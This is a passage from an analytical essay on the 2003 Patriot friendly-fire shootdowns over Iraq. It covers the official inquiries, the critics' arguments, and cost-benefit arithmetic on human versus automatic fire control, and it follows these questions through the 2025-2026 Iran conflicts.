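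Nobody in Kuwait on 19 March could rule out a volley of a dozen missiles. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual for Patriot officers said that an opponent in a regional war might be unable to mount a massive Soviet-style air operation, but that sentence was about aircraft, and the same chapter called tactical ballistic missiles perhaps the most alarming air threat. After a week of single shots, there was much less reason to assume a volley, and commanders could have kept automatic mode in reserve in case one came.

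However, switching between modes has its own dangers, as the order to Echo Battery showed. A screen full of apparent missiles also doesn't prove a massed attack. A rule that turned on automatic fire whenever many tracks appeared would have been most dangerous on 3 April, when the fifteen missiles shown on Echo's screen were probably all friendly aircraft.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

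Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, rounding down from about 4,600. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the theatre had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

If each of the 60 batteries could have seen all 41,000 sorties, there were about 2.5 million opportunities for a mistaken shootdown. The real number was lower because many batteries couldn't see every flight. At 2.5 million, two shootdowns amount to less than one fatal error per million opportunities. That is an excellent record for nearly any machine, but the two shootdowns killed three people.

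The ratio also affects how reliable a missile label is. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, there would be 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so fewer than one in five tracks labelled as missiles would be real. For even odds, the system could mistake no more than about one flight in 4,600. To meet the earlier threshold of two in seven, it could mistake no more than about one in 1,800.

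Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, made the same point about aircraft. *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* (2003) quotes him as saying that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". Postol told the Los Angeles Times that with the Iraqi air force grounded, "there's no reason ever to fire at an airplane". Both were right that any aircraft was almost certainly friendly. But neither crew thought it was firing at an aeroplane, so an order never to shoot at one would not have stopped them. Those odds should have been factored in earlier, when the computer and the crew were deciding whether something was a missile.

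Hawley counts two of Patriot's 11 engagements as fratricides. In ten of the engagements, the computer had labelled the target a ballistic missile, and nine of those were real missiles. In the other, it had labelled the target an anti-radiation missile, but the target was a Tornado.

Nine in ten is above every threshold in the earlier sections, the strictest of which is about three in four. The numbers are small and cover only tracks that had passed whatever checks stopped the rest. Still, they fit the expectation that a fast object falling on a steep arc out of Iraq was usually a ballistic missile. A fast object descending towards an allied air base was usually not the anti-radiation missile it resembled. A battery could have worked this out without wartime data, because Iraq had barely any means of launching such missiles and jets landed at Ali Al Salem day and night.

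### The break-even sum

Suppose a rule would have prevented both shootdowns but made each missile slightly more likely to get through. It saves three lives, and it faces nine missiles, so it pays if it costs less than a third of a life per missile. Let D be the average number of people killed by a missile that gets through, and let L be the loss in interception probability. The rule pays if

9 × L × D < 3, or L < 1 / (3D).

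If a missile kills five people on average, as in the strike on the 2nd Brigade's headquarters, the battery's break-even loss is about 6.7 percentage points. If each missile kills 28, as at the Dhahran barracks, it is 1.2 points. The lower rows of the table use the 1991 average of 0.6 deaths per missile and the upper end of the earlier 2003 estimate, 15 deaths from nine missiles.

| Average deaths per missile that gets through | Affordable loss if the rule prevents both shootdowns | Tornado only | F/A-18 only |
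|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.2 points | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 | 20 points | 13 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 56 points | 37 | 19 |

A rule that prevented only the F/A-18 loss, which killed one man, would break even at a ninth of an extra death per missile. If each missile let through killed five people, a rule that saved all three airmen would break even at about 0.6 extra missiles over the whole war, so a single extra missile hitting a crowded place would cancel the benefit.

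Requiring an operator to approve every shot would probably have lost more lives than it saved. The rule had perhaps an even chance of saving the F/A-18's pilot, so the interception rate could fall by only half the amount in the last column before the rule did more harm than good. That is about 1.1 percentage points if each missile that got through killed five people on average, and 3.3 points if each killed 1.7. Losing the second shot may have lowered the rate by six to eight points. The rule would have saved lives overall only if crews were quick enough to keep the second shot, or if Iraq's missiles were as harmless on average as the Scuds of 1991.

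Requiring an Air Force controller's permission to fire has a larger allowance, at most the figures in the first column, but uses far more of it. If late answers had let two of the nine missiles through, the interception rate would have fallen by 22 percentage points. That is more than the allowance at 1.7 deaths per missile and more than three times the allowance at five. The rule would have saved lives overall if the controllers had answered quickly or the missiles had been nearly harmless, but the state of the radios in March 2003 makes quick answers doubtful.

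Keeping launchers on standby is an intermediate option. With reliable launch warnings, it has almost no drawbacks and might have saved two lives. Without them, it has the same drawbacks as operator approval, and if the computer is in automatic mode, it can also fire as soon as the launchers are made ready, as happened with the F/A-18.

Requiring approval only for shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented any interceptions. The rule would therefore be worthwhile at any value of D, provided it had some chance of saving an aircraft and the batteries didn't lose radars to real anti-radiation missiles. It could save an aircraft by making the crew wait or by giving them an outside opinion. A strong version could have saved the Tornado, while a weak one would have failed but done little harm.

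The calculation uses the deaths that happened, but commanders had to decide before they knew how many people would die. If they thought a missile had a one in a hundred chance of carrying a chemical warhead able to kill 500 people, that would add five expected deaths per missile, raising D from five to ten and halving every allowance in that row. The probability and the death toll are both invented, but a commander who believed the intelligence of the time could easily have picked higher numbers. Gas masks and bunkers would have reduced the expected deaths.

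The calculation also leaves out wounds. The strike on the 2nd Brigade killed five people and wounded 17 soldiers. If three serious wounds count as one death, that missile's toll rises from five deaths to the equivalent of nearly 11, and the allowance for preventing both shootdowns drops from 6.7 points to about 3.1.

Two shootdowns are also a very small sample. If the same war were fought many times, a count of two would be statistically compatible with an average of anywhere from about a quarter of a shootdown per war to seven. The near misses suggest that the average would be higher than two. Alpha Battery could have shot down the second F/A-18, and crews in Kuwait nearly fired at another before the war. An average of four shootdowns instead of two would double the allowances, which would roughly offset the effect of the chemical warhead in the example above.

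Mistaken shots also affect the other pilots who have to fly past the batteries. UPI (2003) reports that more than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day, so Nathan White was one of many pilots with reason to worry about the Patriots. Trench Art quotes one reaction to the F-16's strike on the Patriot radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Pilots who think like that may take longer routes or watch the ground when they should be looking elsewhere, and a few carry missiles that can destroy a radar. Every battery knocked out by its own side leaves part of Kuwait or Iraq without missile defence. Nobody has quantified these effects, but they add to the harm done by a mistaken shot, and so to the delay that a commander should accept to avoid one.

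## How commanders, investigators and critics judged it, 2003 to 2005

Several generals made it fairly clear that they feared a successful missile attack more than the loss of friendly aircraft, though no commander published a figure for how many aircraft he would risk to stop one missile. Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley ran the air campaign from Saudi Arabia and commanded the coalition pilots flying past the Patriots. In *Moseley's Top Mission*, an Air Force Magazine interview from a year after major combat ended, he called stopping Iraq's ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction "our No. 1 mission". He said a successful attack would have been a "strategically dislocating event", especially with chemical or biological warheads.

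### The generals' case

On 5 April 2003, three days after the F/A-18 was lost, Moseley told reporters that commanders had taken every measure to avoid friendly fire, but that battlefield conditions did not always allow them to rule it out. Burnham reported his remarks for the Air Force's news service in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*. Moseley's claim to have taken every measure was too generous, because the battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes, and the RAF's board of inquiry later found that airspace planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions when they set the routes home.

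Lieutenant General McKiernan, the ground commander, showed his confidence in Patriot on 27 March, when he kept his staff at their briefing while an Iraqi missile was on its way. Major General Stanley Green, the Army's senior air defender, told Stars and Stripes that Patriot "did a fantastic job". He said the coalition had flown more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April, so even if Patriot was to blame for both losses, 99.8 per cent of sorties had been safe from it. Two losses in 15,800 sorties is in fact nearer 99.99 per cent, as a rate of 99.8 per cent would mean more than 30 aircraft shot down.

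Victoria Samson, the analyst who also disputed the Army's count of interceptions, replied that Patriot was supposed to be defending against missiles and had made "some really serious, basic errors". She and Green agreed on the number of aircraft lost. Green's figure measures the danger to a pilot on any one flight, which was very small. It is little help in judging how far to trust a Patriot crew that has decided to shoot, since two of the 11 targets that crews fired at were friendly.

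Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate panel on 9 April that Patriot's overall performance was "very good", according to the Los Angeles Times. Asked whether people or machinery had caused the friendly fire, he said, "I think it may be both."

### What the Army said in public and in its own papers

In a December 2004 statement, the U.S. Army called the shootdowns "unfortunate incidents", regretted the deaths and offered condolences to the families. It also credited Patriot with destroying nine missiles and saving "many lives", and promised to reduce the risk of friendly fire through better software, satellite radio and revised procedures. The statement describes operators as receiving "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment" and does not mention automatic mode.

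In September 2003, the Army's air defence school told U.S. Army commanders in an information paper that problems with training, and with connecting Patriot to other systems, may have contributed to the friendly fire. Units had concentrated on passing a standard crew qualification, Table VIII, which limited their ability to carry out their actual missions. The school also found that soldiers knew very little about the data they loaded when starting the system, or how those data affected the air battle. Without that knowledge, crews would struggle to judge when the computer was likely to be wrong.

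The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command was similarly divided. In its written history, the chief of staff said the war should silence Patriot's critics for good. But the history called for a study of electronic interference on the battlefield and for new tactics to deal with it that would also work in Korea, the Arms Control Association reported.

The Army conceded in its working papers much of what outsiders were saying, but left most of it out of its announcement. Joseph Cirincione, who had led the congressional inquiry into Patriot after 1991, attributed the omission to career concerns. "You don't get promoted for reporting bad news," he said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a *60 Minutes* report first broadcast in February 2004. That may be part of the reason, but by his own account the Army had given him a different one in the 1990s, that publishing the faults would help the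 enemy. This is a reasonable argument for keeping radar details secret, but it doesn't explain why the batteries in Jordan and Kuwait were not sharing reports of faults with each other.

Some senior officers wanted to know what had gone wrong with the crews. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then commanding at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's Army Research Laboratory study.

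### Two verdicts on the Tornado

The American and British governments announced their findings on the Tornado on 14 May 2004. Their investigators had shared evidence and agreed on the sequence of events. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Its officials said the failure of the Tornado's transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to the American Forces Press Service.

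The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was the transponder. Five concerned the Patriot side: the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures.

The board accepted that a working transponder would have prevented the shot. Tighter criteria would very likely have prevented it too, and the crew could probably have avoided it by holding fire for longer. When an accident happens only because several things go wrong together, naming one of them as the cause also means choosing who has to change. Central Command pointed to British equipment. Caplin, announcing the British findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

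The board's criticism of firing doctrine bears most on human control. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew did so. Both inquiries cleared the crew of breaking any rule, which strengthens the case against the doctrine because the Army could not blame a careless crew.

The British board could not change American doctrine. According to the Ministry of Defence, it recommended sending its full report to the American boards and asked British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did. Britain could order changes to its own aircraft, and the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure would probably have told the Tornado's crew about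 the fault, but that might not have been enough, because the board also found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

### A reprimand for the tactical director

Central Command published its summary on the F/A-18 shootdown on a Friday evening in December 2004, more than 20 months after the incident. Its chief, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings. The command found that soldiers had broken procedure when they brought the battery to launch status, but a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that investigators had determined "that no disciplinary action was warranted".

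Hawley describes a harsher judgement. An Army board of inquiry recommended that the battalion's tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general. The board thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the interceptors launched, but failed to do so. Hawley doesn't say whether the Army ever issued the reprimand. The two accounts are compatible if somebody above the board rejected its recommendation.

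Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, judging a decision by what became clear only afterwards. The evidence the board had in mind was on a tab on the operator's screen, which showed the target's speed, and Alpha Battery's officers used such flight data to spare the second F/A-18. But White's father told CBS News that it was probably all over within four seconds of his son reporting that the missiles were tracking him, and other accounts put it at under ten. If Hawley is right that the director had meant only to prepare for a shot, the director first had to realise that his order had caused a launch.

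A rebuke for the order itself would have had a firmer basis, since the order broke procedure. Even then, the director had an excuse, because the same Army board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. It is hard to justify punishing an officer for not questioning the system within a few seconds when the board faulted the Army for not teaching officers to do so.

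### The Defense Science Board's verdict

The fullest official judgement came from the Defense Science Board, in a report dated January 2005. An unclassified summary appeared that March. Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory chaired the task force. Most of the other members were consultants or worked for defence firms. The task force's government adviser, Mike Eison, came from the Army office responsible for Patriot and gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting. None of Patriot's best-known public critics is on its list of briefers. Such a panel was likely to be fair to the Army, so its criticisms carry extra weight.

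The Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot performance judged missile defence in the war "a substantial success". It counted three friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16 pilot's strike on a Patriot radar, and warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. It identified three shortfalls, the first two of which extended well beyond Patriot.

The task force found that the encrypted Mode 4 IFF system had "performed very poorly". This did not surprise it, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, but it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. The scale of the air campaign made the problem serious. If Mode 4 had failed on one flight in a hundred, a hypothetical rate, 410 of the 41,000 sorties would have passed the batteries without a valid reply and relied on some other safeguard. The task force wanted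 the Pentagon to fix Mode 4 and add protection such as safe return corridors. Neither measure would reduce the time a crew had to respond to a real missile, although fixed corridors make pilots' routes easier for an enemy to predict.

The task force next addressed situational awareness, meaning a shared picture of the sky. Military planners tended to assume that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis warships exchanged their tracks and agreed on what each track was. The links and software for this did not exist, so a battery "can be very much alone". Some batteries in Iraq had only a weak connection even to their own battalion.

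The third problem was Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software, which the task force found "a poor match to the conditions" of a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. It recommended "more operator involvement and control", which would need new software, displays and training.

The summary doesn't specify how many seconds a crew should take or which decisions it should make. The task force expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time, and gave this as a reason for more human oversight. But a heavier attack leaves an operator less time for each target, and the task force itself thought heavy missile attacks called for a largely automatic design. The recommendation makes most sense as a call for a system that crews can adjust, with automatic fire kept for heavy missile attacks. The task force came close to saying this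 when it asked for a protocol that "allows" more oversight.

The order of the three shortfalls also matters, because giving the Patriot operators more control would have helped the Tornado's crew very little if the system had still given the aircraft the same label and its transponder had still not replied. Fixing the first two shortfalls would have given the operators information on which to base a judgement. The task force hoped that much of the improvement would come from the Medium Extended Air Defense System, which American and European firms were developing. Its batteries would have three radars covering all directions and close links to other defences. The Pentagon planned to complete the change in about 2015, and the task force expected it to be difficult. Until then the Army would have to keep Patriot in good order.

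Guy Shields, a spokesman for Raytheon, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but it is hardly a defence, because the task force criticised the design itself as badly suited to the war.

### What the critics said had happened

Robert Riggs, the Dallas reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, supplied most of the public evidence about false missile alarms. The rules for embedded reporters barred his team from reporting the problems it saw in Kuwait before the invasion, when the reports might have mattered most. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com post, quotes him as saying that soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones for asking other batteries whether a target was real.

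The Army never seriously disputed that the false tracks existed. CBS News quoted an Army report that they had been seen at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". The programme added that the computers usually corrected the error themselves, which helps to explain why there were so few bad shots despite hundreds of false tracks.

Riggs was less reliable on the Tornado. His February 2004 report says in one passage that the aircraft appeared on the radar as a ballistic missile, and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile. The RAF board, which could also draw on American evidence, concluded that the computer had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. The label matters to the argument about automation because a ballistic missile label would have made it much more likely that the computer fired by itself.

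The Military.com post has a similar weakness. It accuses the British of trying to blame human error, meaning poor American doctrine and training. But the RAF board also blamed the criteria in Patriot's software, and it criticised the training for putting too much trust in the system.

Theodore Postol blamed interference between overlapping radars. John Pike, who ran the research organisation GlobalSecurity.org, supported the idea in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), saying the Army "had never planned on having this many Patriot batteries operating together". The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't mention such interference, but the 32nd Command's history does, and Hawley later accepted it as the source of the false track in the F/A-18 case. Postol and Pike were probably right about the interference before the Pentagon was willing to explain itself.

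Postol also suspected a fault in the interceptors. He told MIT Technology Review that an interceptor should search only a limited area around its expected target, but that in two cases interceptors had turned sharply toward jets. That fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18, though Hawley blamed bad luck rather than a fault that engineers could fix. The claim fits the Tornado badly, because Patriot was tracking the Tornado itself and the interceptor had no need to look elsewhere. A narrower search might protect aircraft without slowing a launch, but it could also miss a real missile slightly outside its expected position.

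Philip Coyle, the former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought the main weakness was the software, and he had seen the problem before. A 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests from the early 1990s, CBS News reported. The military confirmed similar trouble in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these exercises, a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down a formation of four F-16s. Coyle believed the people running the programme knew about the problem but gave priority to hitting targets.

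Postol told Riggs that this raised "questions of negligence". Central Command had found no negligence. Both judgements can be right, because Central Command was judging a crew with one minute to decide, while Postol meant an organisation that had had about ten years.

### How much risk to accept

The sharpest disagreement about risk was over whether to keep Patriot operating after the Tornado was lost. Cirincione said the Army should have stood it down until it understood why the system was shooting at aircraft, and called the second loss "unconscionable". Five of the nine interceptions came after the Tornado was lost, including the one over Camp Doha. Standing the batteries down would have saved Nathan White but given up all five interceptions, so it would have saved lives overall only if those five missiles had killed nobody. At the 1991 average of 0.6 deaths each, they would have killed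 three people.

Commanders on 23 March could not have known this, but the evidence they had supported the same conclusion. In under three days the batteries had stopped four missiles and killed two airmen. If that ratio had continued, a stand-down would have saved lives only if each missile that got through killed fewer than half a person on average, which is slightly below even the 1991 figure. Cirincione's condition would also have kept Patriot out of the whole war, because the inquiries took more than a year. His demand that somebody find the fault before the next shot was more reasonable, and holding fire only on targets identified as anti-radiation missiles would have given up far less protection.

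Coyle said in April 2003 that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, "then they need much more restrictive rules of engagement". By March 2005 he was arguing that operators could have more say in the decision to fire without adding too much time. The earlier estimates mostly support him for a battery's first shot, provided the crew is quick, but a battery would more often have lost its second shot to the delay.

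He also thought the poor information reaching the batteries showed that commanders did not consider them very important. Moseley's "No. 1 mission" makes that hard to believe. Haste is a better explanation, because the battery that shot down the Tornado was fighting while its communications equipment was still in transit.

Baker Spring, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, worried that the shootdowns would push the Pentagon into plans that slowed future campaigns, and hoped the Army could solve the problem by modifying Patriot. He told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. For nine missiles to have killed even 200 people, each would have had to kill about 22, nearly as many as died in the strike on the Dhahran barracks. That was possible with chemical warheads, which Iraq turned out not to have. On the evidence available by 2005, five to fifteen lives saved is a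 better guess.

Tony Mason, a retired air vice-marshal advising a British parliamentary inquiry, told CBS News that confusing missiles with aircraft was "not just a minor glitch", as US commanders had suggested it might be. The F-16 pilot, believing a hostile radar had locked on to him, fired without waiting to confirm it. Riggs, who was with the battery he hit, saw everything go white. Coyle said the pilot "did the right thing". Much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot fired in self-defence at something his equipment had identified as hostile. He was lucky that nobody was standing where he hit.

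Dennis White, the father of the F/A-18's pilot, had flown transport aircraft in Vietnam and did not want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he told the Post, and he had earlier told Riggs that he feared the Army might make scapegoats of low-ranking soldiers. But he blamed the Army for not warning Navy and Air Force crews that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. A warning would not have delayed any launches, and pilots could then have pressed for different routes or kept farther from the batteries. Riggs's sources said that in early 2004, Patriot crews training at Fort Bliss were still seeing missiles that did not exist.

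## How later wars and later writers have judged the choice, 2006 to 2026

John Hawley kept studying Patriot after the inquiries closed and gave his fullest assessment of 2003 in *Patriot Wars* in 2017. By then he had more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence. He had become less optimistic about automated weapons but didn't want the Army to give them up.

### Hawley's verdict

Hawley thinks a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together, clearly calls for what he terms near-autonomous operation. The computer runs the engagements while people watch loosely and can still overrule a particular shot. A crew that controls the system too tightly in such an attack also makes a mistake, by trusting the computer too little.

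He calls the Army's use of automatic mode in 2003 imprudent because the Army had not thought hard about how the crowded sky where Patriot operated differed from the edge of space, for which engineers had designed the logic. Prudent users, in his view, accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when to trust it, and have their crews practise on hard cases for a long time. Developers also need to be able to redesign a system after testing it, but the Pentagon usually leaves most serious testing to the end, when little time or money remains for changes.

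In the weeks before the March 2003 invasion, commanders in Kuwait could have told crews to doubt the system, but they couldn't lengthen the crews' training or redesign the controls. Calling the choice of mode "imprudent" is therefore a fairer criticism of the Army of the 1990s than of the generals who took over its crews.

Hawley thinks the crews were poorly prepared, which also makes the generals' choice harder to fault. If a badly trained crew makes any automated system fully automatic in practice, switching to semi-automatic mode would have helped less than it seems. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such a system. Simulators help only a little, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations where human judgement matters most.

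He borrows the design writer Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that still depends on people at critical moments, even though people are bad at being ready for them. He also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complicated system will inevitably produce through unexpected combinations of events. Perrow's theory is a persuasive reason to expect some mistaken shots from Patriot, but it doesn't explain why these two happened. Somebody could have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, sent the Tornado's battery its Mode 1 codes or told crews in Kuwait what crews in Jordan had seen.

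Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's labels. But it barely lengthened the training, and it still moved soldiers out of the control station before they became truly proficient. Operational tests of new software kept producing incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the test script.

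In 2017 the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. Hawley had argued that ballistic missile engagements often left too little time for a controller to approve them. For the rule to work against a large attack, a controller would almost certainly have to approve a whole class of targets in advance. He would then be approving the computer's criteria rather than individual shots.

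### Approval in name only

American air defence units must maintain "positive human control" of their weapons, a requirement that Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. In his experience, it has had little effect on how the Army designs or uses them. Officials are confident they meet it even when that means little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts made a broader version of this argument in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems that used the 2003 shootdowns as evidence. They argued that decades of automation had left many operators with a very small part in decisions to fire, and that governments had come to treat this as normal. In their view, human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses its targets, know what is happening around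 them and can question the computer's recommendations.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on every count. Its training gave it little reason to question the system's label, and with a poor radio link and one minute to decide, it had little means of doing so. If a person fired the missile, as the evidence suggests, the case is a good example of what Bode and Watts describe.

A strict reading of their test would be hard to apply, though. No crew can examine a ballistic missile properly when it has only a few seconds for each target, and few people would want a battery to hold its fire over a crowded camp for that reason. An obvious solution is to exercise control earlier, when planners draw the return routes and programmers write the criteria. This would have helped the Tornado more than requiring a second approval at the console. It works only if people revise those decisions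 as they learn more, and in 2003 the Army was slow to pass on what its crews had learned about false tracks.

### What American policy permits

The Pentagon issued its rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised them in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

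Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons are exempt if a person supervises them, they defend a manned base or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and their targets are things rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles closely fits this description. Even attacks by single missiles, as in 2003, would count, since a missile that arrives within three minutes is time-critical. The main doubt is whether defending a whole city counts as the "local" defence that the exemption covers.

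Under the directive, a supervisor should also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and the operator's display should make the weapon's status clear. The Karbala engagement fell short on both points. Nathan White had less than ten seconds after the launch, and the tactical director apparently didn't realise that bringing launchers to ready would fire them. So a commander following these rules in 2003 could have used automatic mode against missiles, but should have objected to keeping the launchers in standby while the computer stayed in automatic. The rules would have done less to protect the Tornado, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval already meets most of them.

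### Fourteen missiles at Al Udeid

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use, in retaliation for American strikes on its nuclear sites. President Trump said the defenders shot down 13 and let one go because it was heading somewhere harmless. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base with two Patriot batteries, and Qatari Patriot crews had fought beside them. He said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail, and that he believed this was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history.

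The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base and done minor damage. If both counts are right, it was the one the defenders had chosen not to intercept. That should make outsiders a little more careful in judging the missiles that crews ignored in 2003 because the computer predicted a harmless impact.

The nearest part of Iran is almost 300 kilometres from Al Udeid. On the simple arc used in earlier sections, a missile takes a little over four minutes to fly that far. That is longer than the flights to Kuwait in 2003, but a missile with a longer range also falls faster, which leaves less time to fire at it. If the radar reaches 100 kilometres and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to meet the missile 10 kilometres up, about 43 seconds pass between the first track and the last useful moment to fire, compared with 92 seconds for a missile from near Basra. Preparing an interceptor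 takes 20 of those 43 seconds, leaving 23 for people to decide. If two batteries split 14 incoming missiles equally, each crew has about three seconds per missile.

These are rough figures, and judging by Caine's two minutes, satellites and other radars seem to have given the crews early warning. Even so, nobody could have examined each track in turn. Firing two interceptors at each missile, the usual practice in 2003, would also have meant at least 26 launches in a very short time.

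A more important difference from Kuwait is that Al Udeid had almost no friendly aircraft in the air. Iran had given notice of the attack, the Americans had moved many of their aircraft away, and Qatar had closed its airspace before the missiles arrived. F, the harm of hitting a friend, was therefore close to zero, as it was for Safeguard, the nuclear defence from which Patriot's logic reportedly came. In those conditions a battery can shoot at nearly anything with little risk to its own side. Caine did not mention which mode the batteries were using, but conditions could hardly have been better for automatic fire, and they were never that good in Kuwait in 2003.

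### More missiles in a day than in the whole of 2003

The United States, in coordination with Israel, attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The fighting slowed with a ceasefire on 8 April, though some strikes resumed within weeks. *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, reports later remarks by Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's missile defence command. He said the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which ran the Patriots in Kuwait in 2003, had successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the war of June 2025 and neutralised more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in the 2026 war.

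Rafferty's totals cover all the command's weapons, including the longer-range THAAD system and its defences against drones, so they don't measure Patriot's performance alone. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the Americans and their partners had together stopped more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 attack drones. That is roughly 37 ballistic missiles a day over a campaign of about 40 days, whereas Patriot batteries intercepted nine in a month in 2003.

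CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes interception rates as high but not perfect, and says the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, though not enough to hamper American and allied operations. The deadliest attack on American troops was a drone strike that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays the Associated Press, radar never detected the drone, no alarm sounded, and the Army's investigators blamed nobody. The choice between automatic and semi-automatic fire made no difference there, or against the low-flying Seersuckers of 2003, because the crews had nothing on their screens to fire at.

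The 2026 war also put a price on interceptors that commanders in 2003 could mostly ignore. By the CSIS estimates that TWZ reports, the United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before the war and 1,030 at the ceasefire. If batteries fired all the missing ones, they used about 32 a day, more than the 22 that American forces fired in the whole of the 2003 war. A shot at a false track then has a cost even when no aircraft is in the way. Call that cost C. Firing is now the better bet when

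p > (F + C) / (F + M).

Suppose that firing a pair of interceptors leaves a later missile unopposed one time in ten, and that this missile would kill five people. C is then half a life. With a Tornado's crew of two at risk and five people under the incoming missile, the threshold rises from 29 per cent to 36. The figures are invented, but they show why a long missile war gives commanders a reason to want better identification even where no friendly aircraft are flying.

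### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Just after 7 am on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected and survived. In its announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during Iranian attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones, but didn't name the weapon.

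After a friendly fire shootdown in Kuwait, the mention of air defenses there made people think of Patriot, and early rumours blamed it. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* recalled the two shootdowns of 2003 but warned that the cause of the new one might not be known soon.

The Wall Street Journal later attributed all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, quoting three people familiar with initial reports. According to the Journal's account, as relayed by TWZ, the pilot fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account from its own sources, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

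The physical evidence is consistent with a Kuwaiti F/A-18 having shot down the three F-15Es. Footage showed one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, which TWZ thought more typical of a small missile fired from behind than of a heavy one fired from the ground. The survival of all six airmen also suggested a smaller missile. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined a second video, which seems to show the Kuwaiti jet and an F-15E close together in the same frame. Nobody has authenticated the video, but if it is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot was near enough to see what he was shooting at.

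A former F/A-18 pilot explained to Newdick how such a shot works. The pilot selects a heat-seeking missile, the radar locks on to a target almost at once and points the missile at it, and a cue to shoot appears. The missile launches only when the pilot presses the trigger. On this account, the aircraft automates the tracking, but a person made each decision to fire. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch, but not two or three.

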